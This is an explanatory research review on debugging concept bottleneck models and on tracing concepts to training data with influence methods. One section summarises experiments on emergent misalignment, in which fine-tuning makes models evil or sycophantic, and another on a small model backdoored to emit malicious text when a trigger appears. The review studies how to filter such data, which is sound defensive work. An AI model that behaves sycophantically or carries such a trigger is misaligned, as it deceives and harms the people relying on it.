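A search for wrong labels sometimes finds none. *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) gives the example of wings that always appear against a blue background. Every label for "wings" may be correct, but the concept predictor can still learn to detect blue. Correcting labels cannot fix this, because the training data contain no examples that distinguish wings from blue backgrounds.

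*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) addresses a similar problem in CBMs that discover their own concepts. An expert reviews the concepts and removes those that should not affect the answer, such as "beach" in a bird classifier. Removal alone may fail, because other concepts can carry the same information or because the model relied so heavily on the beach that it never learned much about the birds.

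Their method, CBDebug, therefore changes the training data before retraining. It first uses the model's own "beach" values to estimate how much beach each photograph contains. Next it makes a second copy of the data with the species labels shuffled, which breaks any link between beach and species, and trains a classifier to tell the copies apart. If the classifier gives a photograph a probability $\eta$ of coming from the shuffled copy, the photograph's weight in training is

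$$u = \frac{\eta}{1 - \eta}$$

Suppose half the photographs show waterbirds and half show landbirds, and 90% of each kind appear on their usual background. Waterbirds on water then make up 45% of the original data and 25% of the shuffled copy, so their weight is $25/45 \approx 0.56$. Waterbirds on land make up 5% of the original and 25% of the copy, so their weight is $25/5 = 5$. Each waterbird on land now counts nine times as much as one on water, and the background no longer predicts the species.

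Such large weights can make training unstable when the unusual photographs are very rare. CBDebug therefore also alters some of the common photographs, for example by combining a waterbird on water with an image of bamboo. Enouen and Galhotra report that the method improved accuracy on the worst-performing group of images by up to 26% over the original model. The expert must accept or reject each concept for the whole task, so the method cannot keep a concept for one species and remove it for another.

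### Testing the repair

New reviews that contain the same phrase are a better test of the repair than the misrated review, because the developer chose the corrections to fix that review. Testing on a general sample as well can show whether the edit has made other predictions worse.

The test labels need checking too. If the same annotators labelled the test set, they probably marked its pin-drop reviews as loud, so the repaired model would appear to predict noise less accurately even though it had improved. Star ratings are a useful second check because they come from the reviewers, who knew whether the room was quiet.

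Researchers can rarely tell from real data whether a diagnosis identified the right cause. The synthetic benchmarks in *Measuring What Matters* could help, because they let researchers choose the concepts and set the quality of the concept labels. Researchers could insert repeated errors like those in the pin-drop reviews, hide their location from the person making the diagnosis, and count how many labels that person reads before finding them.

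## Can a concept be traced back to the training data that shaped it?

An influence function can score training examples by their effect on a concept if the concept is a number the model computes. Experiments with language models suggest that these scores help filter out harmful training data. We found no test of the method in a CBM.

Koh and Liang's formula estimates how a training example moves the parameters, then multiplies that movement by the gradient of a test loss. Any other quantity that varies smoothly with the parameters can replace the test loss. *Concept-TRAK* (2025) makes such a replacement to trace concepts in image generators back to training data. In February 2026, Kowal and colleagues from FAR.AI and EleutherAI published Concept Influence, a version for language models.

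### Concepts as directions

An ordinary language model has no list of named concepts. Each layer turns a text into a long list of numbers, its activation $a$, and researchers often represent a concept as a direction $v$ in the space of these activations. The dot product $v \cdot a$ then measures how strongly the concept is present in the text.

One way to find a concept's direction is to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that separates the activations of texts with the concept from those of texts without it. The probe's weights form the direction. Another way is to train a sparse autoencoder, a network that needs no concept labels. It learns to rebuild each activation from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once, and people name the features afterwards. For their main experiments, Kowal and colleagues took directions called persona vectors from earlier work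 by Chen and colleagues. Each vector is the average activation of responses with a trait minus the average activation of responses without it.

With $f_v(x) = v \cdot a(x)$ as the concept's activation on a text $x$, the influence of a training example $z$ is

$$I_v(z) = -\nabla_\theta f_v(x_{\text{test}})^\top H^{-1} \nabla_\theta L(z)$$

A positive score means that extra weight on $z$ strengthens the concept in the test text. (The paper prints the formula without the minus sign, which would reverse this meaning, but its filtering experiments treat high scores as strengthening the concept.)

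The Concept Influence formula changes what one measures on a test text, but one still has to choose the text. In the experiments, Kowal and colleagues picked the fine-tuned model's responses that showed the trait most strongly and averaged their gradients.

### The same formula in a CBM

A CBM already computes a value for each concept, so no direction is needed. If the concept predictor $g$ was trained on the concept labels alone, the influence of a training example on concept $j$ is

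$$I_j(z) = -\nabla_\theta g_j(x_{\text{test}})^\top H^{-1} \nabla_\theta L_C(z)$$

where $L_C$ is the concept loss and $H$ is its Hessian.

In the example with ten pin-drop reviews, nine are labelled "loud" and one "quiet", the predicted noise value is 0.9, and the Hessian is 10. Each "loud" review has a gradient of −0.1 and an influence of +0.01, while the "quiet" review has a gradient of 0.9 and an influence of −0.09. The "quiet" review, one of the two with a correct label, therefore has the largest effect.

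The formula estimates that deleting the eight wrongly labelled reviews would lower the noise value to 0.82. Refitting on the two remaining reviews gives 0.5, and correcting the eight labels gives 0.1. Influence on a concept can help a developer find the reviews behind a wrong value, but concept-label influence is better for estimating the effect of correcting their labels.

The formula also divides a training example's influence on the predicted rating among the concepts. If the label predictor is linear and stays fixed, that influence is $\sum_j w_j I_j(z)$. Effects through food and noise can cancel, as with the phrase "packed every night", so a training review may appear to have no influence on the rating even though it shaped both concepts. Refitting the label predictor would add another term.

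The methods of Hu and colleagues and Lin and colleagues come close to this calculation. Both estimate the concept predictor that would result from refitting without certain training examples, so one could run the original and estimated predictors on the same review and subtract one output from the other. Their experiments mostly measure overall performance instead.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the nearest case in a language model, Steerling-8B, which has a concept layer between the main network and the output. Given a passage the model has written, the system searches about 11 billion chunks of training text for similar ones. Madsen and colleagues call this search "a scalable proxy for influence rather than a faithful or causal account". They do not estimate influence because inverting the Hessian is infeasible at that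 scale. The search also uses a representation of the whole passage, so it does not target a single concept. In a test on 1,000 chunks from the index, the search returned the chunk itself among the top ten results in 96.8% of cases. This test checks whether the search finds matching text, but a chunk can resemble a passage without having affected it.

### Shared wording or shared meaning?

Kowal and colleagues changed the target mainly because influence computed from a single test example often favours training examples with similar wording over those with similar meaning. CLIF's matched pairs of reviews share both topic and vocabulary, so they cannot separate similarity in wording from similarity in meaning.

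*Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2022) tests whether attribution methods can find the training sentences that state a fact a model has learned. The researchers fine-tuned a language model, mT5, on sentences that state facts, then tested the methods on facts that the model got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards. One method was TracIn, a relative of influence functions that compares gradients at several points in training without an inverse Hessian. Another was BM25, a standard search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query and does not use the model.

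The score is 100 if a correct sentence always ranks first and 50 if the first correct one always ranks second. BM25, which matches words, scored 77.55. TracIn scored at most 62.38, even though it had to rank only a shortlist that included every correct sentence. This shows that word matching was good at finding the sentences, but not that TracIn failed because it matched words.

A second dataset gave the opposite result. Akyürek and colleagues invented 5,000 entities, gave each one several names, such as "entity-4" and "IV-entity", and paraphrased the relations between them. TracIn, the gradient method, scored 100 on this dataset and BM25 scored 87.69. The dataset differed from the first in more than wording, because the invented facts were also certain to be new to the model, but TracIn could clearly find sentences phrased differently from the query.

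Kowal and colleagues also cite *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* as finding that influential examples share many words with the test input. But in that paper's task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the most influential training pairs had many words in common between their own two sentences. The paper describes these pairs as "ostensibly far from the test input". They shared this pattern of overlap with the test pair, rather than its vocabulary. In the paper's sentiment task, however, training examples containing the test review's most important word tended to have more influence.

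*FASTTRACK* (2024) provides more direct evidence by examining TracIn's errors at tracing facts. TracIn missed sentences that supported a fact but framed the question and answer differently, and it tended to retrieve sentences in which the same word had been hidden for the model to predict. Hiding the same word probably produces similar gradients.

Influence scores also depend on which parameters are used to compute them. A language model stores a separate list of parameters for each word in its vocabulary, and a text produces gradients only for the words it contains. Influence computed from these parameters alone is therefore zero for two texts with no words in common. *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (2022) addresses this objection to its own method by using the markers that open and close every text, whose gradients can reflect the meaning of the whole text. For one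 pair of related sentences with no words in common, the gradient similarity of these markers was 1.15, compared with −0.05 for a less related pair.

The bias is therefore real in some settings, but the evidence is weaker than Kowal and colleagues suggest. Changing the target may not remove the bias. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that language models sometimes represent a sentence as closer to one with similar words than to a paraphrase. A concept direction drawn from such representations could have the same bias.

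### Two cheaper approximations

Concept Influence needs gradients for every training example and an inverse Hessian. Kowal and colleagues derive two simpler scores from it. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the activation with respect to the parameters. By the chain rule, the concept's gradient is $J_{\text{test}}^\top v$ and the training gradient is $J_{\text{train}}^\top \nabla_a L(z)$. Replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix gives

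$$I_v(z) \approx -v^\top J_{\text{test}} J_{\text{train}}^\top \nabla_a L(z)$$

The next step replaces $J_{\text{test}} J_{\text{train}}^\top$ with the identity as well, leaving $-v^\top \nabla_a L(z)$. This is the rate at which the concept would strengthen if the training example's activation moved in the direction that lowers its loss. Such a move should bring the model's own answer $y'$ closer to the training answer $y$, which suggests using the difference between their activations:

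$$v \cdot \big[a(x, y) - a(x, y')\big]$$

Chen and colleagues had already proposed this score, the projection difference. Dropping the model's own answer leaves $v \cdot a(x, y)$, the vector filter.

Suppose two training answers score 5 and 3 on an "evil" direction, and the model's own answers to the same prompts score 4.5 and 0. The vector filter ranks the first training answer higher, although the model already answers that prompt in much the same way. Ranking by projection difference reverses the order, because the differences are 0.5 and 3.

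The derivation explains where the scores come from but doesn't bound their error. Replacing the product of the two $J$ matrices is a drastic step, because that product describes how far training on one text carries over to another. In a CBM with squared error, the projection difference becomes the concept label minus the predicted value, regardless of the test review. A training review about roadworks with a noise label of 1 and a prediction of 0.5 would score 0.5, more than any pin-drop review. But if the model processes the two phrases with different parameters, training on the roadworks review has no effect on the noise value of a pin-drop review.

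### Filtering harmful training data

The main experiments concern emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on narrow harmful data, such as insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. Kowal and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and four datasets: biased opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and wrong answers to school mathematics problems. Half of each dataset was harmful and half benign. A language model scored the fine-tuned models' responses for evil and sycophancy from 0 to 100.

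The researchers scored every training example, removed the highest-scoring ones and fine-tuned the model again. They also fine-tuned models on those examples alone. Unlike in the CLIF experiment with mislabelled reviews, they used the scores to choose which examples to remove, so this experiment tests whether the scores can identify the relevant examples.

Removing the top examples substantially reduced the trait. In some cases, training on only the top 10–20% made a model more evil than training on the whole mixture. Qwen's evil score was about 1 after training on the full insecure-code dataset and roughly ten times higher after training on a selected subset.

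Kowal and colleagues report that Concept Influence beat ordinary influence functions on every dataset and trait, although they claim only comparable performance in the abstract. The projection difference did better than Concept Influence for sycophancy in Qwen on the opinions and medical advice data. The vector filter did well when the harmful data resembled the test questions, but for the trait "evil" it sometimes failed completely on the mathematics data, where the harm consists of wrong sums.

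The cheaper methods save a great deal of time. The figures below are for 1,000 training examples and leave out the calculation of the inverse Hessian, which only the two slowest methods need:

| Method | Seconds | Speed relative to influence functions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary influence functions | 1,161 | 1.0× |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 | 1.0× |
| Projection difference | 142 | 8.2× |
| Vector filter | 57 | 20.4× |

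Both gradient-based methods approximated the Hessian with EK-FAC and, to save memory, used only the models' attention layers. Despite this shared setup, their scores had a correlation of only 0.37 to 0.45 on three of the four datasets, so changing the target changes the ranking considerably.

Kowal and colleagues also used a sparse autoencoder to group training examples by the features they activate. In one test response, the model recommended violent revenge and mentioned identity checks, privacy and free speech. The groups ranked highest by ordinary influence concerned legal terms, tax relief and restaurants, while those ranked highest by Concept Influence concerned slavery, conspiracy theories and crime. This fits the argument about wording, but it is only one response. When the researchers removed whole groups and retrained the model, removing those chosen by Concept Influence again reduced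 evil more than removing those chosen by ordinary influence.

Those experiments use features only to sort the data, but a small additional experiment measures the influence of training data on learned features themselves. The researchers trained a model with 33 million parameters to produce malicious text whenever a prompt contained a trigger, then looked for features that had appeared during this training. Ranking the training data by influence on these features separated malicious from benign examples with an average precision of up to 0.946, compared with 0.5 for a random order. But the malicious examples all shared the trigger, so a search for repeated words might also have found them.

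### A real dataset

OASST1 is a collection of more than 10,000 conversation trees written by volunteers, and about 2–3% of it is toxic. When Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on the English part, the model's score for following instructions rose from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. They then used each method to select the safest part of the data and fine-tuned the model on only that part.

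The vector filter did best. With 5% of the data, the model matched the full dataset's instruction score of 67 and had an evil score of 0.8. Concept Influence did slightly worse than ordinary influence functions at very small data fractions, though the difference was within the error bars. It did better than they did once the selection exceeded 10% of the data.

The evil scores differ by less than two points on a 100-point scale, so the safety gain is small in absolute terms. The discussion of the results also doesn't include a score for a random 5% of the data. If 5% is enough to teach the model to follow instructions, a random 5% might match the instruction score and contain too few toxic conversations to do much harm.

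### How much depends on the direction?

These models have no bottleneck, so their output need not depend on the chosen direction. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), removing the internal features that support a probe lowered the concept's score but left most of the generated words unchanged. Removing the features that support the next word changed that word in 92–100% of cases and barely affected the probe. Tracing data to a probe direction could therefore explain something that the model represents but does not use. The retraining experiments ease this concern for evil and sycophancy because they measure behaviour, but each new direction would need the same check. In a CBM, the label predictor uses the concept values by design, although leakage can still mean that a value does not match the concept it is named after.

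The choice of persona vectors also favoured the concept-level method. Chen and colleagues had built them for the same traits that the judge scored, and each vector summarises many responses, whereas ordinary influence functions used at most five. A developer with a poorer direction would probably see a smaller advantage.

The training images that most influence a concept can depend on which part of the network is probed. Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, trained probes for "snakes" on image classifiers and traced the probes' predictions to training images. In deep layers, the most influential images showed whole snakes, while in an early layer they showed snake-like textures. When the researchers restricted a probe to a few units of a deeper layer, most of the top images had a honeycomb pattern resembling scales.

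Konz and colleagues then removed the 10,000 highest-scoring images, retrained the classifiers and fitted new probes, which detected snakes as well as before. They conclude that a concept draws on many examples rather than a special few. However, each new probe learned from a fixed set of labelled snakes, so it could detect them using whatever shapes and textures the classifier still recognised. This may explain why the result seems to conflict with the language-model results, where removing selected data changed behaviour. A CBM would have no separate set of labels to learn from, because its concept labels are part of the training data and are deleted along with the examples.
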